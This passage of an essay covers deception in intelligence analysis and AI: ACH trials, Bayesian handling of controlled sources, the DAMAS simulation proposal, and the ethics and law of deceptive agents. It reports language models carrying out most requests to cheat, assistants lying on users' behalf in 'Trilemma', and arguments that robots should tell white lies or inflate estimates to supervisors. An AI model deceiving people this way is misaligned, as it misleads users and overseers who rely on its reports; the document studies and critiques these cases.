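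Another objection is that real intelligence problems are much messier. Dhami and colleagues answer that they see no reason why ACH should help with hard problems if it doesn't help with an easy one. But their task supplied all the hypotheses, so it couldn't test whether ACH helps analysts think of possibilities they would have missed. The captive had also taken a truth serum, which ruled out deception from the start. The trial is good evidence against expecting ACH to improve calculations of probability, but it provides little evidence about whether ACH helps analysts notice a controlled source.

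Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, used the same experiment to look for a better method than ACH, which did not make the analysts' probabilities more accurate. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities to be consistent with one another, for example by making them add up to 100%, and then averaged them across analysts. Together, these steps reduced the error by 61%. An agency could do the same with several analysts' estimates of a northern attack, although averaging wouldn't help if the same false report had misled them all.

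Martha Whitesmith's experiment came closer to a real case by using a disguised version of the intelligence about Saddam Hussein's biological and nuclear weapons that had supported the invasion of Iraq (*The Efficacy of ACH in Mitigating Serial Position Effects and Confirmation Bias*, 2020). The version of ACH taught to British analysts had no statistically significant effect on confirmation bias, or on the tendency to give evidence more or less weight because of when it arrived. The experiment had less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized benefit, so this is also weak evidence that ACH has no benefit. The possibility of deception or dishonesty affected participants' judgements of credibility more than any other factor.

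The main defence of ACH predates these trials. According to the 1999 chapter, no procedure can guarantee a correct answer, but ACH leads analysts through a sound process and leaves a record of how they reached their conclusion. If two analysts disagree about the northern attack, they can compare matrices and find that one trusts the bridge log and the other doesn't. Heuer later argued that this makes ACH especially useful in groups, but Dhami and colleagues say there is little evidence for that so far. Their finding that over a third of the trained analysts didn't follow their own matrix weakens the claim that ACH records how analysts reason.

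A more relevant trial would include sources that might be lying. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) gave 227 participants a task in which the reliability of the sources varied. A researcher could adapt this design by telling participants that some of the unreliable sources work for the enemy, then checking whether those who use ACH identify the enemy sources more often than those who don't.

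### Calculating with a source that may be controlled

Bayes' theorem gives the answer that ACH only approximates. Suppose the analyst puts the chance of a northern attack at 30%. An honest source reports E 90% of the time if the attack will come in the north and 10% of the time if it won't. A controlled source always points the wrong way, so it reports E only if the attack will come in the south. There is a 30% chance that the source is controlled, wherever the attack will come. The calculation multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the report, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 100%:

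| Hypothesis | Before the report | Chance of a report of E | After the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| North; source honest | 21% | 90% | 42% |
| South; source honest | 49% | 10% | 11% |
| North; source controlled | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| South; source controlled | 21% | 100% | 47% |

The report raises the chance of a northern attack from 30% to 42%. If the source were certain to be honest, that chance would rise to 79%. The report also raises the chance that the source is controlled, from 30% to 47%.

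Heuer reports that people tend to either accept doubtful evidence fully or reject it. An analyst who judged the source "probably honest" and then forgot the doubt would put the chance of a northern attack at 79%, and one who rejected the report would leave it at 30%. Both estimates would be wrong by more than 10 percentage points.

The analyst can now add the photograph of the equipment in the south to the same calculation. Suppose the chance of getting such a photograph is 5% if the attack is coming in the north, 60% if it is coming in the south and nobody is hiding the equipment, and 30% if it is coming in the south and the enemy is trying to hide the equipment. The probability of a northern attack falls to 9%. A controlled source remains the most likely explanation at 62%, but the probability of an honest mistake rises from 11% to 29%, because the photograph is more likely if nobody is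 hiding the equipment.

The calculation also gives another reason for deceivers to tell people what they expect. Suppose the source had said that the equipment was still in the south. This fits what the analyst already thought, so the chance of a southern attack rises from 70% to 80%, and the chance that the source is controlled falls from 30% to 16%. An enemy planning to attack in the north could therefore use a single message to strengthen the analyst's mistaken belief and make its source look more honest, even if the analyst made no error in reasoning.

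### When to read a report in reverse

The effect of the report depends on how likely the source is to be controlled:

| Chance that the source is controlled | Chance of a northern attack after a report of E |
|---|---|
| 0% | 79% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 30% | 42% |
| 44% | 30% |
| 60% | 19% |
| 100% | 0% |

At about 44% the report has no effect. Below that, it makes a northern attack more likely, and above it, less likely. If *c* is the chance of control, the turning point comes where E is equally likely whether the attack is northern or southern:

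0.9 × (1 − *c*) = 0.1 × (1 − *c*) + *c*, so *c* = 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44

The 30% starting estimate doesn't appear in this equation, so the turning point would be the same for an analyst who expected a northern attack. The turning point does depend on how well informed an honest source would be. If honest sources were right only 70% of the time, the report would be evidence against a northern attack once the chance that the source was controlled passed about 29%.

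For Sarkadi and colleagues' sceptical analyst, trust of 0.4 could mean a 60% chance of control. A denial of E should then raise the chance of a northern attack from 30% to 43%, but the sceptic becomes certain of one.

Even a cautious reversal depends on a controlled source always misleading, but real controllers have reasons to include true reports, such as protecting the source's reputation. If a controlled source misleads 80% of the time and otherwise tells the truth, the turning point rises from 44% to 57%. If it misleads 60% of the time, the turning point is 80%. If it misleads half the time, its reports contain no information about the attack, so the analyst should never reverse them. In that case, with a 30% chance of control, a report of E would raise the chance of a northern attack to 60%, compared with 42% if a controlled source always misled. Analysts who want to reverse a report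 therefore need to know both how likely the enemy is to control a source and how it uses the ones it controls. They also need to allow for an enemy who expects the reversal, as with the third-order source described earlier.

A modeller can use these figures to test an analyst built from a language model. Each briefing would state the probabilities, and the modeller would raise the chance that the source is controlled in steps from 0% to 100%. A model that reasons correctly should switch from treating the report as evidence for its claim to treating it as evidence against at about 44%. That threshold should move if the modeller adds that controlled sources sometimes tell the truth.

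Looking for a second source is often more useful than deciding whether to reverse the first source's report. If another source with the same accuracy and the same 30% chance of being controlled by the enemy also reports E, the chance of a northern attack rises from 42% to 55%, provided that control of one source is independent of control of the other. If the enemy controls either both sources or neither, the chance rises only to 44%.

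## Turning simulations into explanations for analysts

An analyst can use the calculations in the previous section to estimate how likely it is that the enemy controls a source, but not to explain how the deception worked or what would have prevented it. In his DAMAS proposal, Sarkadi wants to answer those questions with simulations. AI specialists would build models of conversations and whole societies and put them in a software library. Analysts would use the models to compare rival explanations of a case and pick the one that best accounts for the evidence, a method philosophers call inference to the best explanation. When analysts knew of evidence that didn't fit the models, the specialists would revise them.

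### Design principles and layers

Sarkadi sets out three design principles. Representational power means the framework can represent the agents' surroundings, what they can say, what they believe about the world and each other, and what changes those beliefs. An analyst needs all these to ask what would have happened if something had been different. Modularity with scalability means specialists can add a new kind of deceiver, or a larger society, without rewriting the rest. Usability means analysts can find out why the agents acted as they did.

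His example of a modular platform is JaCaMo, which already exists and combines a programming tool for each of three layers:

| Layer | Tool | Contents in the northern attack |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Jason | The beliefs, goals and plans of the source and the analyst |
| Environment | CArtAgO | The roads, the bridging equipment, the bridge log and the camera |
| Organisation | Moise | Who may question the source, and any rule about finding a second one |

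To test the earlier rule that analysts must find a second source, the modeller would change only the organisation layer. The layers are not completely independent, though. A real enemy who learned of the rule might recruit a second source, so the modeller may have to change the deceiver as well.

An analyst could ask for the story of a simulation run from the point of view of one agent, several agents or an all-knowing observer. The source's version would include the plan to deceive, while the analyst's would not. Sarkadi also wants software agents that tell these stories, answer questions about them and adapt to what the listener already knows.

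### The argument against single-purpose models

Sarkadi's case for a common framework runs roughly as follows:

1. Deception involves processes at several levels, from one agent's reasoning to the behaviour of a society.
2. These processes affect one another.
3. Most AI models of deception represent one process and leave out the others.
4. Such a model cannot explain deception as a whole.
5. Researchers should therefore connect their models in a framework that covers all the levels.

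He compares this with the neuroscientist David Marr's argument that nobody can explain how the mind works from the chemistry of neurons alone.

The first three premises are well supported. The fourth is probably true, but analysts seldom need to explain deception as a whole, and for many questions the two-agent model of the northern attack is enough. Even when levels interact, the output of one model can be used as the input to another. For example, a model of conversations could estimate the share of lies that analysts catch, and a population model could use that estimate to calculate how far lying will spread. The argument doesn't show that one framework must cover everything.

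A model of everything is also hard to test. Suppose it has ten settings that nobody has measured, such as the deceiver's skill, and each can be low, medium or high. That makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 versions of the model. If the record of a historical case consists of eight yes-or-no facts, there are only 2⁸ = 256 possible records, which is about 230 versions per record. A modeller could probably find a version to fit any of them, so finding one that fits the actual record would be very weak evidence for the model.

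A defender of DAMAS can reply that modularity lets researchers test the parts separately. If experiments fixed seven of the ten settings, only 27 versions would remain, and at least 229 of the 256 possible records would contradict all of them. This is a good reply where the experiments exist, but there are no good estimates for several of the human traits these models need. Parts that work separately can also fail when combined. A modeller can at least report every version that fits the record. If the cause is an enemy plot in some of them and an honest mistake in others, the record isn't enough to tell which one happened.

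Predicting facts that the modeller hasn't seen is a stronger test than matching known ones. Philosophers disagree about whether a theory gains more support from new evidence than from evidence it was built to fit. Using a probability model of a criminal case, Mortera and Thompson (2025) found in *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* that new evidence can give stronger or weaker support, depending on the circumstances. Prediction gives stronger support here because a modeller who chooses among 59,049 versions after seeing the record will probably find a match even if the model is wrong. If each of the eight facts was as likely as not, a version chosen beforehand would have only a 1 in 256 chance of matching them all by luck.

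### Stories anchored in evidence

Sarkadi recommends turning simulations into explanations with a method that Floris Bex developed for criminal cases. *A hybrid formal theory of arguments, stories and criminal evidence* (Bex, van Koppen and colleagues, 2010) gives a logical version of it. In this method, a story is a series of events linked by cause and effect. Arguments connect evidence to particular events in the story, which Sarkadi calls anchoring.

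In one Dutch case, a man died of a gunshot during a quarrel at the home of his daughter's former boyfriend. The prosecution said that the boyfriend drew a gun and fired. The boyfriend said that the daughter's mother took a gun from her purse, and that it went off when he pushed her hand away. Both stories explain the death, so the court has to examine the evidence for the other events in each story, such as the daughter's testimony that the boyfriend had a gun. An opponent can rebut an argument by arguing for the opposite conclusion, or undercut it by showing that the inference fails in this case, perhaps because the daughter is lying.

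Bex and colleagues combine stories and arguments because each has a weakness that the other can correct. A list of arguments doesn't show how the events fit together, while a story can be convincing without any evidence. Bex and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier research that "good stories" can push out "true stories".

In the northern attack, suppose the source claims to have watched the equipment go north on Monday, and a photograph from Tuesday seems to show it in the south. Two stories can explain this:

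| The source is controlled | Evidence | The northern attack is real | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The enemy plans to attack in the south | None | The enemy plans to attack in the north | None |
| The equipment stays in the south | The photograph | The equipment goes north by rail on Monday | The source's report |
| The enemy tells the source to say it has gone north | None | The enemy sets up inflatable bridges in the south | None |

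The photograph and the report rebut each other. Each story also contains a reason to undercut the other's evidence, since neither a report from a controlled source nor a photograph of inflatable bridges shows where the equipment is. There is no evidence yet that the source is controlled or that the bridges are inflatable, so the result is a tie.

Now suppose a radar image shows that the objects in the south are steel. The analyst has good reason to trust the photograph over the report, and the equipment is probably in the south. But the image doesn't show that the enemy controls the source, who may have honestly mistaken other trucks for bridging equipment.

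One test that Bex and colleagues describe could mislead the analyst here. Under this test, a story is more coherent if it is complete, meaning that it includes an event that gives someone a goal, the action they take and its consequence. The story of the controlled source has all of these parts, but the story of an honest mistake lacks a goal because nobody intends to make one. The test therefore tends to favour deception even when both stories fit the evidence equally well.

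Analysts should also ask what evidence is missing. *Reconciling Bayesian Epistemology and Narration-based Approaches to Judiciary Fact-finding* (2017) includes missing evidence among its criteria for comparing stories, and allows for a story that predicts at least one of several traces without predicting which. If the equipment went north by rail, the analyst might expect a loading record, a cancelled passenger train or extra guards at a station. Suppose the analyst had a 50% chance of learning of each, independently of the others, and that none would occur without the rail journey. The chance of finding none would be 12.5% if the journey took place and 100% if it didn't, so finding none would divide the odds of the journey by eight.

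A simulation could test whether the events in a story would lead to the evidence. For example, it could replace the previous section's guess that equipment the enemy is trying to hide has a 30% chance of being photographed. The modeller would program an enemy that tries to hide its equipment, run the simulation many times and count how often the equipment is clearly photographed. The result would be only as accurate as the modeller's estimate of how well the enemy hides equipment.

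### Tools that analysts have tried

*Supporting Reasoning with Different Types of Evidence in Intelligence Analysis* (Toniolo, Norman and colleagues, 2015) presents CISpaces, an argument-based tool in which analysts draw a diagram of claims that support or attack one another. The program looks for the largest consistent sets of claims that can withstand attacks from the rest of the diagram, and offers each set as a possible explanation. If an analyst labels a link as cause and effect, the program suggests questions, such as whether there is evidence that the cause occurred. When the analyst selects a question, the program adds a negative answer to the diagram, and the conclusion may lose its support unless the analyst can counter that answer.

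In their fictional example, people and livestock in a city fall ill, and the analysts suspect bacteria in the water supply. The program collects reports from ten residents about their tap water. Six say it is clear, which the analyst counts as evidence against contamination. The average temperature is 21 degrees, which counts as evidence for contamination because it is above the analyst's threshold of 20. The program adds both arguments to the diagram. It also traces where each claim came from, and shows that the biologists who reported waterborne bacteria had been investigating something else. This helps analysts to question evidence, but the program doesn't simulate a deceiver.

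The 2015 paper left controlled experiments to future work. For *Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis* (Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues, 2022), six British and American analysts watched a ten-minute video of CISpaces and filled in a questionnaire. Their answers were mostly favourable, and several thought the tool would suit long-term analysis, but one said drawing the diagrams would make the work take ten times as long. The paper concludes that the methods may improve analysts' performance, but the participants didn't use the tool themselves and nobody measured their accuracy.

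A successor, CISpaces.org, extracts information from Twitter and drafts explanations for reports. The 2022 paper also cites an evaluation that found better reports from SWARM, a platform where groups write analyses together. The 2022 volume of the argumentation handbook from Castagna and colleagues cites a study in which argument templates, combined with analysts' usual techniques, improved critical thinking. Researchers used the hybrid theory to build AVERS, a program for crime analysts. *Argumentation Models for Cyber Attribution* (2016) uses arguments to identify attackers in a hacking contest, and can represent a team that uses an attack method to mislead investigators. Contests are useful for testing because the organisers can know who attacked whom.

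Language models might reduce the time analysts spend on diagrams. Mirsky and colleagues suggest using these models to extract arguments from text, but point out that the formal guarantees then depend on whether the extracted arguments are accurate and complete. They recommend keeping links to the original evidence and letting users correct the result.

These are the parts of DAMAS that exist and the parts that remain proposals:

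| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Deceivers that simulate their targets | Working programs for small examples |
| Population models of deception | Working simulations, separate from the deceivers above |
| JaCaMo | An existing general-purpose platform |
| Bex's theory and argument-based tools | A formal theory and working prototypes |
| A shared library that connects the models | Proposal |
| Programs that turn simulated events into stories for analysts | Proposal for DAMAS, and a research aim |
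| A trial of the whole framework with analysts | Not possible until someone builds it |

Sarkadi calls the paper a work in progress and describes what the framework would do "if developed". According to his research profile at the Royal Academy of Engineering, his work aims to generate narratives from multi-agent interactions, but the profile reports no results.

### Errors inherited from theory

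Sarkadi hopes that a properly developed DAMAS could ensure "bias-free" analysis of deception. The EU-funded project iBorderCtrl gives reason to doubt this. It developed technology for border checks between 2016 and 2019 and tested it in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Travellers answered questions from an animated border guard through a webcam, and software scored their facial movements for signs of deceit. Its designers had assumed that lies show in the face, although decades of experiments had found such signs to be weak or absent. Software applies an assumption like this more consistently, but its results can still be biased if the assumption is wrong.

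A simulation can make a wrong assumption about deception harder to notice. Suppose a modeller assumes that 60% of lying sources and 20% of honest ones look away, when 40% of both actually do. A detector that flags everyone who looks away would correctly judge 60% of the simulated liars and 80% of the simulated honest sources, an average of 70%. With real sources it would average 50%, the same as guessing. Running more simulations would not reveal the mistake, because every simulated source is built on the same wrong assumption.

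More data about people may not be enough if the data come from too narrow a group. The University of Sharjah's press release *AI best suited to catch liars*, about a review of machine-learning lie detectors, reports that the detectors can't yet account for differences in culture, language and gender.

DAMAS would avoid iBorderCtrl's mistake, because Sarkadi rejects theories that rely mainly on visible cues. But the theories he prefers differ on whether lying takes extra effort, so a modeller who assumes one answer may introduce an error. Sarkadi warns, citing a critique of iBorderCtrl, that bias-prone theories lead to errors in this kind of analysis. He suggests that Bex's method could expose such errors when evidence from outside the model contradicts the agents' behaviour. The method would not help with undiscovered deceptions, because they leave no evidence that analysts recognise.

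Tecuci, Schum and colleagues (2013) make the more realistic claim that TIACRITIS, their assistant for analysts, can help to recognise and "partially counter" biases. They also discuss biases in witnesses, in the handling of evidence and in the people who read intelligence reports. Better reasoning by the analyst would not remove all of these.

### A fair validation

A fair test of DAMAS would use historical cases that the modellers had never seen. Historians would choose them from opened archives and include honest mistakes and attacks that involved no deception, so that a tool that labelled every case as deception would score badly. They would also change names and places, because an analyst or a language model that recognised the Normandy landings could answer from prior knowledge. The modellers would have to finalise their program and its settings before the historians released any evidence.

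The researchers would then randomly assign analysts to three groups. One would use its normal methods, another would use argument diagrams, and the last would use both diagrams and simulations. The diagram-only group is needed to tell whether any benefit comes from the simulations or just from writing the arguments down. All the groups should have the same total time, including time to set up the tool.

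The analysts would receive evidence in stages. At each stage they would give a probability for every explanation and predict what the next documents would show. One way to score a probability is to square its distance from the truth. If a source was honest, an analyst who was 90% sure it was controlled would get 0.81 penalty points, and one who was 60% sure would get 0.36. Historians who didn't know which group each analyst was in would judge whether the analyst's written explanation identified the cause of the false belief.

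The test would need far more than six analysts. Researchers would need about 170 independent judgements in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 65% correct. If every analyst judged six cases, each group would need at least 29 analysts, and probably more, because judgements by the same person are not fully independent. The researchers could not replace them with simulated analysts. Mirsky and colleagues say that simulated partners can help find failures but are no substitute for evidence about how people learn and whom they trust.

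In a few extra cases, the researchers could secretly give some analysts a simulation with deliberately wrong settings and tell them afterwards. If those analysts were as confident in its stories as analysts given the correct version, the tool would be persuasive whether or not it was right. Even a good result would apply only to deceptions that somebody eventually discovered, since historians can't supply undiscovered ones for the test.

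## Judging when deceptive agents may be built and used

In the trial proposed above, researchers would briefly deceive real people, because they would secretly give some analysts a faulty simulation and tell them only afterwards. Most modellers never deceive people, because the lies in their work pass between programs. An ethical judgement therefore has to distinguish between simulating deception, building an agent that can deceive people, and letting it deceive them.

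The BDI source in the northern attack is a simulation whose answers go only to another program. But if a source is built from a language model, the messages it writes for a simulated analyst might also fool a human one. A modeller may therefore build a capable deceiver without meaning to. If the army connects such a source to an enemy officer's inbox, or to its own officers' inboxes without telling them, the army is letting it deceive people.

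### What makes deception wrong

On a Kantian view, deceivers use people for a purpose they have no chance to accept or refuse, since a deception works only if the target doesn't know about it. Kant notoriously held that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where the intended victim is. Consequentialists judge a deception by its effects, so they approve of that lie if it saves the victim. The philosopher Sissela Bok argues that people can't cooperate unless they can mostly trust what others tell them, and that liars tend to overlook the damage they do to that trust. She asks would-be liars to look for an honest alternative first, and then to consider whether they could defend the lie in public.

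| View | Simulating deception | Building a capable deceiver | Letting it deceive people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantian | No objection, unless the programs are persons | Wrong if the purpose is to deceive people without their consent | Wrong, unless they have agreed to it, as in a game |
| Consequentialist | Right if the knowledge prevents more harm than it causes | Depends on who could get hold of the agent | Depends on the effects, including those on later trust |
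| Trust-based (Bok) | Betrays nobody's trust | The builders should be able to defend their purpose in public | Only if no honest alternative would work, and under a policy they could announce |

An exercise in which officers have agreed to question sources that may lie can be acceptable under all three views. The trial could meet the same standard if the researchers told analysts beforehand that some materials might be wrong, without saying which. They would have to warn every group, because the warning might make analysts trust the simulation less.

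A rule against lying still allows an agent to deceive people with true statements. *Should My Agent Lie for Me?* (Sarkadi, Mei and Awad, 2023) describes an advertising machine that never states anything false. It exploits the fact that most people wrongly think a quarter is more than a third to make a deal look better than a competitor's. The paper cites Roy Sorensen's argument that even Kant would permit a deceiver to rely on the target's own bad reasoning. A consequentialist would ask how much the customers lose, and Bok would ask whether the company could explain its method in the advertisement itself.

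### The defence of research

The case for building models of deception has three premises:

1. Nobody can counter deception without understanding it.
2. Nobody can understand it well enough without models.
3. The resulting knowledge helps defenders more than deceivers.

The claim that defence requires understanding has exceptions. A bank that phones customers before making a large transfer can stop many frauds without knowing how they work, and the anomaly tests described earlier can expose a deceiver whose trick nobody has worked out. But deceivers adapt, and once fraudsters learn to redirect the customer's calls, the bank has to understand the new trick to stop it. The claim is therefore more convincing for defences that have to last.

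Sarkadi argues that people need models to make informed decisions about deceptive agents, because they have to know how such agents will interact with humans and with each other. He warns that the agents may improve faster than our ability to explain them. Psychologists have learned about lying mainly from experiments, and intelligence analysts from past cases, but neither method can show what would happen in a society with many artificial deceivers, because there is no record of such a society to study. This is a good reason to simulate deception, but a weaker reason to build a capable deceiver, since a simple model, such as a payoff table with three strategies, may be enough to answer the question.

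The claim that the knowledge favours defenders is the hardest to establish, because deceivers also read research and can practise against a published detector. Researchers can reply that deceivers already know the basic tricks, and that armies, for example, already know a false report about bridges can suggest an attack.

The balance also depends on how many people use the defence. Suppose fraudsters make 1,000 attempts a year and 10% succeed. A paper then describes a new trick and a defence against it. Attempts rise to 1,500, and the success rate falls to 6% against people who use the defence but stays at 10% against everyone else. Successful frauds fall from 100 to 90 if everyone uses the defence, but rise to 120 if only half do. In this example, the paper reduces fraud only if more than five people in six use the defence.

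The premise also treats defenders and deceivers as different groups, but intelligence services are both. A fellowship programme of the British intelligence community supported the survey by Sarkadi and colleagues. That support doesn't discredit the work, but it means that defenders may use the results to deceive.

Researchers can improve the balance of benefits and harms by choosing what to release. A population model gives a fraudster little practical help, while a language model trained to deceive is ready to use. *AI Deception* (2023) makes a similar distinction, recommending that governments fund research on detecting AI deception and require risk assessments for systems capable of it.

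### Deceiving people for good ends

Some researchers want agents that deceive people. In a 2017 interview with Gizmodo, the philosopher Alistair Isaac and the computer scientist Will Bridewell pointed out that people get along better by complimenting haircuts they don't like. They argue that robots working closely with people will need the same skill. Such a robot must represent what others believe, know standing norms such as "be truthful", and have ulterior motives that can override those norms. According to Danaher's *Robot Betrayal*, they find deception acceptable when the ulterior motive serves a greater good.

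Isaac uses the example of the murderer to support this. A robot that can't lie can only stay silent, but one that can lie could send the murderer the wrong way. This is a strong argument against an absolute ban, but it does little to justify white lies, where less is at stake and there is usually an honest alternative. Bridewell also defends telling a supervisor that a task will take three times as long as expected. If a robot expects a repair to take four days and says 12, the supervisor won't make plans that a small delay would ruin, but may leave the next team idle for eight days. Saying "probably four days, at worst 12" would protect those plans just as well without misleading the supervisor.

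Designers of ordinary software already deceive users for the users' own benefit. A progress bar may move smoothly while the program advances in jumps, so that users don't think it has crashed. Eytan Adar, Desney Tan and Jaime Teevan called such designs "benevolent deception" in 2013. Swaminathan and Danks (2023) argue in *When Can My AI Lie?* that some systems need to mislead a biased user whose decisions affect other people. Suppose a doctor habitually halves the risks that a program reports for one group of patients. If the program reports a 20% risk as 40%, the doctor will treat it as 20%. But an unbiased colleague who sees the same figure will overestimate the risk, and so will the doctor after unlearning the habit.

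The evidence on benevolent deception is mixed. Sarkadi and colleagues cite one experiment in which bots got more cooperation from people when they hid that they were bots. They also cite a study in which lies told for others' benefit increased trust in the liar's kindness but damaged trust in the liar's integrity. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) reports that lay users seem open to deception by a robot teammate when the deception is guaranteed to help the team. But it notes that a faulty sensor could make a well-meant lie harmful, and that teammates might then blame the robot more than they would for an honest mistake.

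Bridewell answers worries about deceptive robots by saying that people evaluate what they hear before they believe it. According to truth-default theory, people often believe what they hear without evaluating it. This makes white lies easier to tell, but it also leaves people less protected when a robot's judgement is wrong.

### Hidden purposes and banal deception

Danaher divides robot deception into three kinds: deception about the outside world, about abilities or feelings the robot lacks, and about abilities or states it has but hides. For deception about the outside world, such as a false report about bridging equipment, Danaher would apply the same standards to robots as to humans. Hidden abilities are more troubling, as when a household robot turns its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera keeps recording. Danaher calls this betrayal and wants special protections against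 it.

By contrast, Danaher thinks that a robot's displays of feeling are usually not deceptive. People have to judge one another's feelings from behaviour, and on this view they should judge robots the same way, so a robot that consistently acts like a friend can be one. However, people also use other evidence. They discount a salesperson's warmth when they learn about the commission, and could reasonably discount a chatbot's affection if they learned that its developers had trained it to keep customers paying. Danaher himself advises asking whose motives a robot's signals serve, and this chatbot's signals would serve the company's.

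In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) focus on the person deceived. They argue that a robot can deceive people without anyone intending it, and that such deception is wrong when it harms individuals or society. AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie* (2024) describes a survey in which people accepted lies that spared someone pain, but not deception about the robot's capabilities.

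The media scholar Simone Natale calls it "banal deception" when a technology's ordinary design creates false impressions without the machine having any goal to deceive. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems*, apply the term to ChatGPT, whose conversational style encourages people to treat it as human. They surveyed 220 British and American users who had received answers they considered deceptive. Afterwards, 54% kept using ChatGPT, 39% used it less and 7% stopped. Half held its designers responsible, 21% blamed ChatGPT and 10% blamed users. Only 9% of respondents checked every answer.

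The team also interviewed 12 of these users in early 2024. One had asked for leading figures in marketing and received a list of real and invented people. A solicitor who checked almost every answer admitted to accepting answers on unfamiliar subjects as true.

The survey can't show how common banal deception is, because it left out everyone who had never noticed a false answer, including the people ChatGPT had fooled most completely. The most common complaints were about oversimplified answers (54%) and outdated ones (42%). Most of the definitions discussed earlier would count these as errors rather than deception, unless the design survived because it misled people.

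### Whether people accept agents that deceive for them

Sarkadi, Mei and Awad recruited 810 Americans online and kept the 424 who passed attention checks and finished. Each read five stories about a deceptive worker: a secretary, a marketing expert, a lawyer, and spokespeople for a drug company and a government. For some participants the worker was a human and for others an AI system. The deception benefited the participant, targeted the participant, or involved only other people. Participants gave ratings from 0 to 10, and the AI system made this much difference:

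| Rating | Change when the deceiver was an AI system | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| How permissible the deceiver's behaviour was | +0.02 | No |
| Trust in the deceiver | −0.01 | No |
| Willingness to acquire its services | +0.03 | No |
| Responsibility of the person who benefited | −0.53 | Yes |
| Responsibility of the deceiver | −0.30 | No |

The effect on permissibility is small, at most about 0.4 points in either direction after allowing for chance. Whether participants were the beneficiaries or the targets also made no significant difference. The regression implies an average permissibility rating of about 7, so participants were fairly tolerant. More religious participants rated both permissibility and trust higher. The regression table shows no effect of conservatism on trust in deceivers, although the paper states that conservatives trusted them more.

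The questionnaire may partly explain why participants held the beneficiary less responsible. Those who read about an AI system could also blame its developers, an option that didn't exist for human workers. The study also had no honest workers for comparison, so it can't show whether people prefer an agent that deceives for them to one that doesn't. The marketing machine, at least, never says anything false, so its ratings are about misleading people rather than lying to them.

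### Delegating dishonesty

Behaviour is better evidence than opinions about imaginary workers. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked people to report ten private die rolls and paid them 1 cent for each point reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine do it. The results were similar in two experiments, with 597 and 801 participants:

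| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose the data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to request cheating when they don't have to spell it out. The dial's design may also have contributed to the dishonesty. It had seven settings, so if only the accuracy end counted as honest, random choices would have produced about 14% honesty. Carelessness probably isn't the main explanation, because participants who had to specify a report for each roll mostly did so honestly. But a dial with five compromises between honesty and profit may tempt people who would never write "report a 6 when I roll a 2".

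When 390 other participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, there was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more often than they asked people. Human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, even though refusing lost them money, but language models carried out about 95% in the die game and 60% in a tax-evasion game in which the tax went to the Red Cross.

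The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's instructions. General reminders about honesty worked less well. The models tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) are now old, but newer ones have a related problem. In *Trilemma* (2026), assistants arrange work on behalf of their users. One assistant, whose user wanted to avoid a colleague, accepted another appointment and then gave it as the reason for turning down a task. When the user had no such wish, the assistant asked to move the appointment instead. An instruction never to lie for the user didn't lower the rate of false claims. One assistant reasoned that praising its user's suitability for a task would contradict the evidence, then decided the praise was "not a lie". A developer who wants honest assistants should therefore forbid them to mislead people, and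 name the misleading acts that the task encourages.

Experience can also make people more willing to deceive through an agent. USC Viterbi's *When Bots Do the Negotiating* (2020) reports that as little as ten minutes of unpleasant negotiation could increase people's intention to use deceptive tactics later. People with little negotiating experience were also willing to use such tactics when a virtual agent negotiated for them.

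### The European ban on deceptive techniques

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use deceptive techniques, but only under these conditions:

- The technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
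- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A robot that praises a bad haircut doesn't break this rule, because nobody suffers significant harm. A sales agent that hides the risks of a loan and talks a customer into ruinous debt probably does. Since a distorting effect is enough, a regulator need not prove that anyone meant to distort the customer's behaviour. However, the article refers to "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", and lawyers could dispute whether "purposefully" applies to both adjectives.

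The EU amended the Act in 2026 but kept this ban. Legislators adopted the amendment on 8 July and it entered into force on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendment adds bans on AI systems that produce sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. These bans have applied since 2 December 2026. The Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Companies must generally make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, so they could not normally use bots that win cooperation by passing as human.

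Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the EU AI Act applies to any provider that puts AI systems on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, which covers most simulations of deception. It also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an army that used the deceptive source would have to judge that use by the law of war instead.

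### Lawful ruses and perfidy

The law of war permits most of the tricks in the northern attack. *Ruses of war*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross, lists camouflage, decoys, feints, mock operations and false information among lawful ruses. But *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* states that killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy is illegal. Perfidy means leading enemies to believe that the law of war protects someone, with the intention of betraying that belief. The guide's examples include feigning illness and pretending to be a civilian.

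| Act | Status |
|---|---|
| The source falsely reports that the equipment has moved north | Lawful ruse |
| The army sets up inflatable bridges | Lawful ruse |
| Soldiers pretend to surrender, then shoot the troops who come to accept | Perfidy |
| Soldiers approach a bridge in a false ambulance and shoot its guards | Perfidy |
| The army paints red crosses on its bridging trucks to protect them from attack | Illegal misuse of the emblem, even if it harms nobody |

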